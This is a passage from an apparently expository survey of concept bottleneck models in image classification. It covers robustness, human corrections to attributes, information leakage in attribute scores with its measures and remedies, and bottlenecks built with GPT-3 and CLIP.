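The ordinary model learns d weights from noisy labels, while the bottleneck learns only k weights from those labels and the rest from the attributes. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and σ_Y² = 1, the bottleneck is guaranteed to have at most a tenth of the ordinary model's excess error if σ_C² = 0.1, but only at most 91% of it if σ_C² = 10. Attributes therefore help most when they are few and cleaner than the labels. The analysis assumes that the attributes are complete.

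A bottleneck can also help when a cue that predicted the label in training no longer does. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared in one kind of place, such as a forest path, but for the test the researchers shuffled the places. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48.2% to 49.6%.

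During training, the background perfectly predicted the species but was a poor guide to "black wings", because birds of many species have black wings and so they appeared on many backgrounds. The bottlenecks still misnamed almost half the birds and got about 7% of the attributes wrong, twice the error rate on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of attributes to protect against misleading backgrounds in this way.

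Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, found no general gain in robustness from a bottleneck. They used a program that generates bird images, altered each image slightly and recorded how often the label changed. The bottleneck's label changed more often than the ordinary network's at every strength of alteration, although only one difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, the labels from both networks almost never changed. These results don't contradict those on shuffled backgrounds, because they came from a bottleneck that used only 15 bird attributes and was built on an already trained network. A bottleneck should also help when a misleading cue is correlated with the species but not with the attributes, and the generated images had no such cue.

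### Correcting attributes by hand

Koh and colleagues use the term "intervention" for editing h by hand and rerunning the second step. They simulated an expert by taking the replacement values from the annotations. For the knees, correcting two findings reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They chose which findings to correct first by testing which corrections helped most on separate patients.

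The training method affected how much corrections helped. After the researchers corrected all ten findings, independent training gave the lowest error, because its second step had learned from annotated values. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other methods. A joint network with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received correct findings, because its second step relied on scores that no longer matched the findings they were named after.

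Replacing the three-layer second step with a weighted sum also made corrections less effective, even though accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. Therefore, neither label error nor attribute error is enough to predict how well a bottleneck responds to corrections.

For the birds, the researchers corrected related attributes in groups, such as all those for wing colour, and only if the part was visible. The error fell substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. The replacement values came from the species' attribute list, which is the same for every bird of that species and different from every other species' list. Each correction therefore gave the classifier information about the correct species, taken from a list that a person looking at an unfamiliar bird would not have.

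Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested corrections by real people. In one study, 342 participants decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. In another, 363 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. The bottleneck had six attributes, and the model's label was correct for eight of the ten items each participant saw. The table gives the percentage of participants' decisions that were correct.

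| Help from the classifier | Sparrows | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 76 |
| Label | 79 | 81 |
| Label and attributes | 82 | 83 |
| Label and attributes that people could change | 83 | 83 |

Seeing or changing attributes did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy compared with seeing the label alone. About a third of the people who could change attributes never did. The others were 86% accurate on the sparrows, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the label, but those who changed attributes may simply have been more motivated. Attributes helped more clearly with emails that the classifier got wrong. People who saw the attributes judged 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

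People also changed attributes that were already right. In the sparrow study they changed 33% of the wrong attributes and 5% of the right ones. If a share e of the attributes is wrong and every change is final, the changes improve the list only when

0.33e > 0.05(1 − e), or e > 0.13.

People reviewing the emails changed 22% of the wrong attributes and 9% of the right ones. At those rates, they would remove more errors than they introduced only if e, the share of attributes the classifier got wrong, exceeded 0.29. The emails' attributes were matters of judgement, such as whether a message put the reader under time pressure. If people made changes at the same rates to the output of a classifier that gets 97% of its attributes right, they would introduce more errors than they removed. The simulated expert of Koh and colleagues never changes a correct attribute, so their results are closer to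 an upper limit on what corrections can achieve.

Intervening on an attribute gives reliable evidence about how the second step uses it. If changing "bone spur" from present to absent lowers the grade, the grade for that X-ray depended on the bone spur score, because nothing else changed. If the second step also received information from the image by another route, its response to the edit would no longer show how it uses the attribute alone.

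The intervention does not show why the first step predicted a bone spur, which may have been because of the spur itself or something that often accompanies one. It also does not show what causes the patient's arthritis. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help to predict arthritis without causing it. In that case, correcting the swelling score can improve the predicted grade, although reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

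### Where the accuracy on the birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined the first step on the bird dataset. They began by testing how well the species could be identified from the attributes that workers had marked in each photograph. They gave these attributes directly to three kinds of classifier, without the image or the first step's possible errors. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while common bottlenecks exceed 70% accuracy.

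This figure is not a strict limit, because the workers made mistakes and a yes or no discards differences of degree that a network can detect in the photograph. But a bottleneck trained on the same per-photograph attributes reached 58%. Even after the researchers rounded its scores to yes or no, a simple classifier using them reached 52%. The predicted attributes thus contained more information about the species than the annotated ones did.

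The majority vote makes it even easier for the network to predict what is typical of a species instead of what is visible in the photograph. The species lists agree with the workers' answers for only about 82% of pairs of photograph and attribute, or 84% counting only the answers that workers were certain of. A first step that matched the workers' answers exactly would therefore have an error of about 18% on the usual test. Koh and colleagues' networks had errors of about 3%, which they could reach only by predicting the species' typical attributes.

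Some of those reports may still be accurate about the sample. If a bird with a striped breast is photographed from behind, the species list correctly includes the stripes even though the photograph does not show them. But in nearly two thirds of the disagreements, a worker marked an attribute that the species list marks as absent. In many species, males and females or adults and young look different, and a majority vote gives them all the same attributes.

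Saralajew and colleagues tested where in the image the additional information came from by restricting how much of the image the first step could use for each attribute. One network could use the whole image, which was 224 pixels wide, while the others computed each score from a single square patch. The researchers trained these networks only to predict the species lists, then trained a simple classifier to name the species from the scores.

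| What each attribute score can depend on | Attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the accuracy disappeared when the scores could no longer depend on the whole bird and its surroundings. Small patches also make real attributes, such as wing shape, harder to see, so some of the lost accuracy had come from recognizing those attributes. The networks may also differ in other ways. For the 33-pixel patches, adding joint training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered attribute accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Training the scores to predict the label had changed what they meant, which the joint loss allows.

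Even when restricted to small patches, the network often scored attributes from the wrong part of the bird. The researchers compared the patch that produced each attribute score with the marked position of the body part. For attributes of the head, 80% of the patches were close to the right part, but for attributes of the body only 18% were. Many scores for the body, wings and tail came from the head, which is often enough to identify the species. A network trained on the workers' answers for each photograph did better for the body, at 46%, but worse for the head, at 59%, and only 8% of its patches for the tail were close.

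Blurring parts of the bird confirmed this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scores for head attributes fell by 0.755 on average when the researchers blurred the head. When they blurred the other parts, the scores for those parts' attributes fell by only 0.135.

In the extreme case, the first step identifies the species and writes down its attributes, and the second step looks up which species has those attributes. This is the loophole of placing the label inside h, except that the label is encoded across 112 entries. Each entry has a readable name and may be true of the bird, but the list provides no independent evidence for the label.

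It also makes corrections less dependable. Suppose the score for "striped tail" really depends on the head, and the second step has been trained to use that score as evidence about the species as a whole. If a birdwatcher looks at the tail and corrects the score, the second step will use the corrected score as if it came from the head. Saralajew and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections lead to the wrong species.

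## Hidden information in attribute scores

Saralajew and colleagues found that the bird attributes a network predicts can reveal more about the species than the attributes people mark. A second step that receives only the attribute scores can still use this extra information, because the scores are numbers and the attribute names only affect how people read them.

A classifier for two equally common bird species, A and B, could have "striped breast" as its only attribute. Suppose every bird of both species has stripes, and people read any score above 0.5 as "present". The first step outputs 0.51 for species A and 0.59 for species B, and the second step answers "B" if the score is above 0.55. Every label is correct, every report of stripes is true, and the label is computed only from the score. But stripes cannot distinguish the two species, so the first step must have used something else,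 perhaps the beak, and encoded the result in the second decimal place of the score.

We can then no longer derive what a label means. An experiment on the bird can confirm that a score above 0.5 means stripes, but the label depends on whether the score is above 0.55, and none of the tested hypotheses is about that threshold. Correcting the scores also lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, because a birdwatcher who sees the stripes and sets the score to 1 gets the label "B" for every bird.

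Researchers call this extra information leakage, and joint training encourages it. If the first step gives every bird a score of 0.99, the average loss on the attribute is −log 0.99 = 0.010, but the second step can do no better than chance on the species, so its loss is log 2 = 0.69. Lowering the score to 0.98 for species A raises the average attribute loss by only 0.005, and a second step that is sensitive enough to the difference can reduce its loss to almost zero. This lowers the total loss whenever λ, the weight on the attribute loss, is below about 136, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds.

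### Odd and even digits

Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found it in a first step trained without any labels. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no 4s or 5s. The two attributes were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was "no" for every image, so a second step given the correct answers could only guess whether a digit was even. The researchers trained the first step on the attributes, kept it fixed, and then trained the second step on its two scores. The second step was right for 69% of new images.

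The scores varied because a network's score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not a 4". An image that looks slightly like a 4 gets a higher score than one that looks nothing like it, although both scores mean "no". Two such scores roughly describe the digit's shape. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the first principal component, the direction in which the images differ most. This component alone could predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

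The example is extreme, since a network that has never seen a 4 can't have learned what one looks like. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested artificial data in which all three attributes occurred, exactly one per case. A second step that received the correct attribute got 74.5% of the labels right. The first step identified the attribute correctly in 87.0% of cases, yet a second step trained on its scores got 95.9% of the labels right, so it must have used other information in the scores. A network without attributes reached 99.3%, which suggests that the first step had passed on most of the input. When the researchers forced the scores to lie between 0 and 1, the second step's accuracy fell to 89.5%, so the amount of leakage also depends on design details.

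Leaving out an important attribute makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues used a task with three independent numbers, where the label is positive if at least two of them are above zero. Given only the signs of the first two numbers, a second step can be right at most 75% of the time, because the label depends on the third number whenever those signs differ. A jointly trained bottleneck with attributes for just these two signs was right more than 90% of the time. Each of its two scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed third score to capture the missing attribute didn't reliably help. In some runs the score didn't capture it, and sometimes it held information about the other two attributes.

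### Knee X-rays with one finding

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a similar effect in knee X-rays. They trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten findings and compared them with a second step that received the correct value of that finding. The table gives the error in the knee grade, on the scale from 0 to 3.

| Second step receives | One finding (range over the ten) | All ten findings |
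|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Correct values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one score predicted the grade almost as well as ten. For one of the findings, the error in the predicted grade was 0.44 with the score and 0.80 with the correct value. That score was therefore mostly an estimate of the grade, labelled with the finding's name. With sequential and independent training, the errors were much closer to those with correct values, which makes the leakage in the digits experiment seem less typical of real findings.

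Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to see which parts of a bird photograph affected each score. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. Heat maps made after training are weak evidence, and the researchers suspect that existing heat-map methods may not suit bottlenecks. Saralajew and colleagues' blurring tests support the same conclusion more directly. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) also altered parts of the input that should not matter to an attribute and found that the predicted attributes often changed.

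A score computed from the wrong part of the bird doesn't necessarily leak information. If all birds with red heads had yellow legs and no others did, a network could infer yellow legs from the head and always be right. The score would then contain exactly the information its name conveys. It would be wrong for a new species with a red head and black legs, but comparing scores with the correct values on the old species could not reveal this problem.

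### Measuring leakage

Let hᵢ be the score for attribute i, cᵢ the attribute's correct value and y* the correct label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, by Parisini and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of leakage, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines with mutual information. Leakage between concepts occurs when a score says more about another attribute j than the correct value would:

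MI(hᵢ; cⱼ) > MI(cᵢ; cⱼ).

Leakage about the task occurs when a score says more about the label than the correct value would:

MI(hᵢ; y*) > MI(cᵢ; y*).

The right-hand sides account for real correlations. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so even a perfect wing score contains some information about the tail, and only information beyond that counts as leakage. But such an inequality can miss leakage when the score is also noisy. If a wing score loses some information about the wings and gains the same amount of information about the species from elsewhere, the two sides can be equal.

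Parisini and colleagues estimate both kinds from data. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a single quantity for the whole list of scores:

MI(y*; h | c) = H(y* | c) − H(y* | h, c).

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. In the striped-breast example, the correct attribute leaves one bit of uncertainty between the two species and the score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. In the digits experiment, an accuracy of 69% implies a leakage of at least 0.1 bits.

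Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two entropies by training one classifier to predict the label from the correct attributes and another to predict it from the correct attributes and the scores together. The difference between the classifiers' average losses is the estimate of the extra information in the scores. The researchers tested this method on artificial data with 50 or 200 attributes, where they controlled how much of this information the scores contained. As they reduced it, the estimates fell in nearly every setting. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the most dependable results. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for an amount of information. Errors in either classifier can distort the difference, so a small estimate does not prove that the scores contain no extra information.

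This measure also cannot detect leakage on the standard bird dataset. The majority vote gives every species a unique attribute list, so the correct list leaves no uncertainty about the species. H(y* | c) is therefore zero, and so is the measured leakage, whatever scores the network produces. Using the measure on this dataset requires attributes that people marked for each photograph.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), by Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, traces leakage to the training objective. Ordinary training requires each attribute to be recoverable from its score but doesn't limit what else the score contains. The title is too strong in one respect, since the label still depends on the image only through the scores.

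The remedy in that paper is to add a component that predicts each score from the correct attribute, and to penalize whatever part of the score it can't predict during training. In the example, the component's only input is that the stripes are present, so its best prediction is 0.55, and training pushes 0.51 and 0.59 towards each other. If the penalty worked perfectly, the score would show only whether the attribute is present or absent. It could then no longer indicate uncertainty about a blurred photograph, which is a legitimate use of the decimals.

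### Yes/no answers and independent training

Independent training removes the reward for encoding extra information in the decimals of the scores, because the second step is trained only on correct attributes. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only one of the three training methods that achieves the purpose of bottlenecks. However, it doesn't change which parts of the input the first step uses, and it is less accurate than joint training.

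Another remedy is to give the second step only yes or no for each attribute. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the second step on correct yes/no answers. For a new image, their program treats the scores as probabilities, draws 200 lists of yes/no answers for all attributes, and averages the second step's predictions. If "fur" has a score of 0.9, about 180 of the lists include it. The final prediction still reflects uncertainty about the attributes, but the second step can't learn to extract hidden information from the scores.

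Drawing each answer separately produces impossible lists. If a photograph might show fur or scales, each with a probability of one half, a quarter of the lists contain both and another quarter contain neither. Havasi and colleagues therefore let each prediction depend on the answers already drawn:

P(c | x) = P(c₁ | x) × P(c₂ | x, c₁) × P(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) × …

An autoregressive model predicts each attribute from the ones already in the list, so once a list includes fur, the probability of scales drops to nearly zero. When a person corrects an attribute, the program gives more weight to lists that fit the correction, which can also change other attributes.

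The table shows their results for the birds. In the middle column, a photograph counts as correct only if all 112 attributes match the species' list.

| Bird classifier | All attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Scores, sequential training | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
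| Yes/no answers | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes/no answers, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Redundant attributes can make up for a few errors, so a classifier can name the species from a faulty list even if its scores don't leak. Havasi and colleagues argue that it can't, but they have stronger evidence of leakage from corrections. Sequentially and jointly trained classifiers still misnamed some birds after the researchers had corrected every attribute, even though the full list determines the species. The second step had come to depend on the decimals in the scores, which the corrections removed.

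The autoregressive model nearly matches the best jointly trained classifier and responds well to corrections, but it takes longer to train. Based on the times Havasi and colleagues report, training on the bird data took about 4.6 hours instead of 53 minutes.

The two percentages for the autoregressive model are suspiciously close. The network may identify the species first and then output that species' attributes, which is easier when each prediction can depend on earlier ones. Havasi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

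Yes/no answers can also predict a label without giving a meaningful reason for it. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and divided them with random planes through the space of pixel values. Each plane defined an attribute, with "yes" for images on one side and "no" for images on the other. They then used these attributes to predict whether the digit was even.

| Number of random attributes | Accuracy from correct yes/no answers | Accuracy from scores |
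|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

They conclude that yes/no answers can leak too. The middle column isn't leakage under the definitions based on mutual information, because the answers are correct and contain only what the attributes state. It shows that good accuracy isn't evidence that the attributes are sensible. Yes/no answers leak only if the first step's mistakes depend on the label, for example if it wrongly reports a striped tail on every crow.

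### Side channels and benign leakage

All these remedies lose accuracy when the attributes are incomplete. An alternative is to give the second step the missing information openly, through a side channel of unnamed numbers computed from the image. For the birds, Havasi and colleagues added 100 unnamed yes/no variables and a small network that predicts them from the named attributes. With the side channel on, the program takes the unnamed variables from the image. Turning it off replaces them with the network's predictions, so the label then depends only on the named attributes.

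When the researchers trained with only some of the attribute groups, the classifier matched the accuracy of a jointly trained one with the side channel on. With it off, it did as well as a classifier that had no side channel. The difference between the two modes also gives an estimate of how complete the attributes are:

C = MI(y*; c) / MI(y*; c, x).

C is 1 if the image adds no information about the label beyond the named attributes, and 0 if the attributes carry no information about the label. A user can check a single image in a similar way by switching off the side channel. If the label changes, the named attributes alone do not produce the original label.

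Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* goes further and argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Complete attribute lists are rare because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every attribute a task will need. A classifier that uses only an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and people are unlikely to use it. The second step therefore needs the information about the label that the image provides beyond the attributes, MI(y*; x | c). Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies this information without interfering with corrections.

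The definition splits what the second step receives for each attribute, hᵢ, into two parts. The part aᵢ represents the named attribute, and a correction changes only this part. The remainder rᵢ holds the extra information. With r for all the remainders together, leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

1. Sufficiency: MI(y*; r | c) ≈ MI(y*; x | c). The remainders contain everything about the label that the image adds to the named attributes.
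2. Localisation: MI(y*; aᵢ | rᵢ, h₋ᵢ) ≈ MI(y*; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ), where −i means all attributes except i. Once the rest is known, the named part says as much about the label as the real attribute would.

The striped-breast classifier fails because it stores extra information in the same number as the attribute, so correcting the attribute erases that information. If the first step output 1 for the stripes and a separate number for the species, the correction would do no harm.

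The two conditions concern only the information in the scores. A second step could still ignore the named parts and use the remainders alone, and corrections would then have no effect. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the loss under full intervention:

L_int = average of L_Y(g(a = c, r), y*).

For each training image, the program replaces all the named parts with their correct values, leaves the remainders unchanged, runs the second step again and penalises errors in the resulting label. In the limit where this penalty outweighs everything else, the method becomes independent training. For one type of network, the extra run lengthened training by only about 10%.

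The new term encourages sufficiency for a simple reason. With the usual loss for classification, the best possible second step has an average loss of

H(y* | c, r) = H(y* | c) − MI(y*; r | c).

Training can't change H(y* | c), so it can reduce the loss only by putting more of the missing information into r. This assumes that corrections don't change r and that the second step is flexible enough. There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading an attribute where the correct value always appears is simpler than storing it again elsewhere. The paper's evidence is an ordinary network trained with L_int but without any loss for predicting attributes. The 22 neurons that the program overwrote with correct values during training came to predict those attributes, with an average AUC of 0.81.

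### The experiment with 22 bird attributes

To test benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga used the two bird classifiers mentioned earlier, one with only 22 attributes and one with the same attributes plus 500 unnamed numbers. The attributes came from 7 randomly chosen groups of the 28, and the second classifier was trained with L_int.

| | 22 attributes only | 22 attributes and 500 unnamed numbers |
|---|---|---|
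| Species correct | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Attribute AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The side channel raised accuracy by almost 26 percentage points and barely reduced how well the network predicted the attributes. After enough corrections, the classifier with the side channel was more accurate than the strict classifier with all 22 attributes corrected. Without L_int, corrections had little effect on the side-channel classifier.

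Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two classifiers used the attributes. In both, the second step was a weighted sum for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for a species belonged to the same attributes in both classifiers. The average was 4.45 for two strict classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and 2.01 for a classifier with a side channel but no L_int. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the other classifier should not count as interpretable if the strict one does.

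The comparison shows that the named attributes kept their relative importance, but it doesn't show how much the unnamed numbers contributed in total. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, five weights of 1 can change a score by at most 5, while 500 weights of 0.05 can change it by up to 25. The gap in accuracy suggests that the total contribution was large, since the unnamed numbers made the difference between a wrong label and the right one for at least a quarter of the birds.

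The paper repeats the tests on four other sets of attributes and images, with similar results. On a dataset of scenes with only about 20 images per class, the side channel could memorise the training images, so Espinosa Zarlenga had to switch off 75% of it at random during training.

### Whether a partial explanation is enough

A classifier with a side channel lacks the intermediary property with respect to the named attributes. Its label is y = g(a, r), so two birds with the same 22 attributes can get different labels, and nobody can explain the difference from the attributes alone. Tapli and colleagues reject side channels for this reason. Counting the 500 numbers as part of the interpretable variable would restore the formula y = g(h), but no one can say what the numbers mean, so no one can test whether they describe the bird correctly.

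Espinosa Zarlenga answers that users of a strict classifier with incomplete attributes don't get a full explanation either. Experts often explain their judgements only in part, and partial explanations are still useful. If both classifiers' explanations are partial, the more accurate classifier is preferable.

This answer confuses explaining a label with explaining a species. The 22 attributes don't fully explain what makes a bird a crow, but they do fully explain why the strict classifier output "crow", because it used nothing else to compute the label. The strict classifier's explanations are complete, but its labels are wrong more than half the time. Adding the side channel makes the labels usually right, but the explanations are then only partial. A birdwatcher who wants the name of a bird should prefer the classifier with the side channel. A doctor who has to check the grounds for an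 operation may have reason to prefer the strict one, because if a finding turns out to be false, she can work out how that affects the label.

Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that critics never define the interpretability that leakage supposedly destroys, which makes their claim impossible to refute. But the intermediary form does provide a definite test, which is whether inputs with the same named attributes always get the same label. The classifier with 500 unnamed numbers fails this test. An ordinary jointly trained bottleneck also fails if the decimals in its attribute scores encode extra information, and that failure is harder to notice. A side channel is better in this respect because everyone can see where the unexplained information enters.

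### Corrections that make the label worse

L_int trains the second step for when a person corrects every attribute. In practice people correct only a few, so the classifier uses a mixture of corrected and uncorrected values. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied the effects of these partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026).

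For a set S of corrected attributes, they define the harm as the change in the average loss on the label,

harm(S) = loss after correcting S − loss before any correction,

with the side channel held fixed. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

In their proof's example, a named attribute c and an unnamed factor u are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the task is to predict y* = c + 10u. (The proof allows any multiplier above 1 in place of 10.) The first step gets c wrong 1% of the time. The side channel records only whether u equals the reported value of c. The second step combines this record with the reported value to recover u.

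Let c be 1 and u be 0, so the correct answer is 1. The first step wrongly outputs 0 for c, and the side channel records "same", because u is also 0. The second step predicts 0 + 10 × 0 = 0, which is off by 1. If a person then corrects c to 1, the side channel still holds "same", so the second step computes u as 1 and predicts 1 + 10 × 1 = 11, which is off by 10. Over all cases, correcting c raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.

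The side channel was useful only in combination with the first step's mistake, so it stopped helping once the mistake was corrected. But the proof is less worrying for classifiers, because the prediction is wrong in 1% of cases both before and after the corrections, and only the size of the error grows. If all wrong labels counted equally, the corrections would do no harm here. The example also concerns the two conditions for benign leakage, not a classifier that training with L_int would produce.

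Verghese and colleagues therefore tested trained classifiers on the birds. They put together 80 sets of 50 attributes and, for each set, trained three classifiers with side channels. They then corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded whether the average loss ever rose above its starting value.

To reduce such rises, they added a second term to the training loss of one of the classifiers. It picks a random set of already corrected attributes, corrects one more and penalises any increase:

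L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

This term can't alter the predicted attributes, so training has to adapt the side channel and the second step instead.

| Training | Orders with a harmful stage | Average of the largest harm along the way | Species correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With L_int | 91.2% | 0.0054 | 78.21% |
| With L_int and L_mono | 51.4% | 0.0004 | 78.11% |

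With L_int alone, correcting all the attributes slightly reduced the loss on average, but in most orders of correction the classifier at some stage did worse than it had before any correction. Adding L_mono made these stages rarer and milder, with almost no effect on accuracy. Corrections did harm more often when the attributes left out more of what determined the species, which is the situation the defence of leakage is meant to cover.

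The harm was frequent but small. A rise of 0.0054 in the average loss would be hard to notice, and even with L_mono, an order counted toward the 51.4% if the loss rose at all. Averages can hide larger effects on single birds, though, and a person who corrects one attribute of one photograph cannot tell whether that correction helps. The experiment also assumed that every correction was right. The people Bogani and colleagues studied sometimes changed attributes that were already correct, and neither L_int nor L_mono prepares a classifier for that.

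## Attributes named and scored by language models

Most image collections come with class labels but no attributes, and paying people to add them is expensive. ImageNet, for example, has more than a million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Researchers have built concept bottlenecks for such collections by using two ready-made networks instead of annotators. A language model lists attributes for each class, and a vision-language model, which measures how well a text fits an image, scores every image for each attribute. A weighted sum of the scores then determines the label.

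Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this approach to build the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet. "Label-free" here means only that the method needs no attribute labels. It still learns from the correct class of every training image.

### One method from start to finish

The method starts with a trained network that converts an image into a list of numbers, its features z. For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important attributes for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For a goldfish, the answers included a bright orange colour and a long, flowing tail.

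Five filters then shorten the list. Most use CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images. CLIP converts images and texts into vectors of the same length, and a text scores high for an image when their vectors point in similar directions. The table shows the effect of the filters on the 177 concepts that GPT-3 produced for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

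| What the filter removes | Example | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Names longer than 30 characters | white spots on the fur (in some cases) | 174 |
| Names too similar to a class (similarity above 0.85) | a cat | 164 |
| Names too similar to another concept (above 0.9) | 4 wheels, because "four wheels" is already there | 154 |
| Concepts with low CLIP scores even on their five best images | legs | 147 |
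| Concepts whose CLIP scores the first step can't reproduce | a wheel | 142 |

The second filter helps keep the label out of h, but the ImageNet list still contains "a poodle", which explains very little about the label "miniature poodle". The fourth filter, meant to remove concepts that the images don't show, removed "legs" from a collection full of horses, deer and dogs, so a low CLIP score is poor evidence that something is absent.

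The first step computes the concept scores from the features as h = Az, where the matrix A has one row of weights per concept. To fit a row, the program lists the concept's scores on all training images, q, and CLIP's scores on the same images, p. It rescales both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry and maximises

similarity = (q³ · p³) / (|q³| |p³|).

Cubing turns a score of 3 into 27 but leaves a score of 1 unchanged, so the match matters most on images where the concept is strongest. The fifth filter then drops every concept with a similarity below 0.45 on new images.

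The second step gives each class a score, Wh + b, and picks the class with the highest. Fitting W includes a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues adjusted the penalty until each class had 25 to 35 nonzero weights. The label depends only on the concept scores, with no residual part, so the classifier has the intermediary form. It labelled a photograph of a strainer "poke bonnet", a kind of hat, but changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 changed the label to "strainer".

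The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The second column is for the original network with its last layer cut to 25–35 weights per class.

| Images | Original network | Original, few weights | Bottleneck, few weights | Bottleneck, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| 100 kinds of object | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 67.9 |
| Birds | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
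| Scenes | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 74.1 |

The bottleneck lost two to five percentage points of accuracy. On scene images, almost all of that loss came from limiting the weights, but removing the limit makes the rule unreadable. In the example Oikarinen and colleagues show, the ten most important of about 4,500 concepts account for almost none of the decision.

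LaBo, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the matrix A and computes the label directly from CLIP's scores. According to *V2C-CBM* (2025), GPT-3 writes a separate set of concepts for each class for LaBo, and an optimisation procedure selects among them. LaBo also has no residual part. One version of post-hoc concept bottlenecks (2022) does have one, a side channel computed directly from the features z.

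Some of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks suggest that the choice of concepts has little effect on accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.3% with the filters and 86.6% without any. When they had GPT-3 write a new list for ImageNet, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the new classifier gave noticeably different explanations for the same photographs.

### Random words

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-3's bird attributes with strings of one to five random English words. A classifier using CLIP's scores for 512 of these strings identified the species as well as one using scores for 512 attributes from GPT-3. Accuracy changed little with 256 strings and fell sharply only with about 64.

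This is possible because a concept score is a weighted sum of the image's features, and enough different sums reveal the features themselves. Suppose an image has only two features, z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, and the concepts are "necktie" and "loud music", with the scores

h₁ = z₁ + z₂ = 4 and h₂ = z₁ − z₂ = 2.

The second step can recover both features from the two scores, since z₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and z₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2. So it can compute any label that it could compute from the features directly, whatever names people give the scores.

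The vectors of random words point in very different directions, so each new score adds information. Yan and colleagues also tried phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", whose vectors are similar. Small sets of these phrases did better than random words because wing colour is relevant to birds, but large sets did worse because the phrases largely repeated one another.

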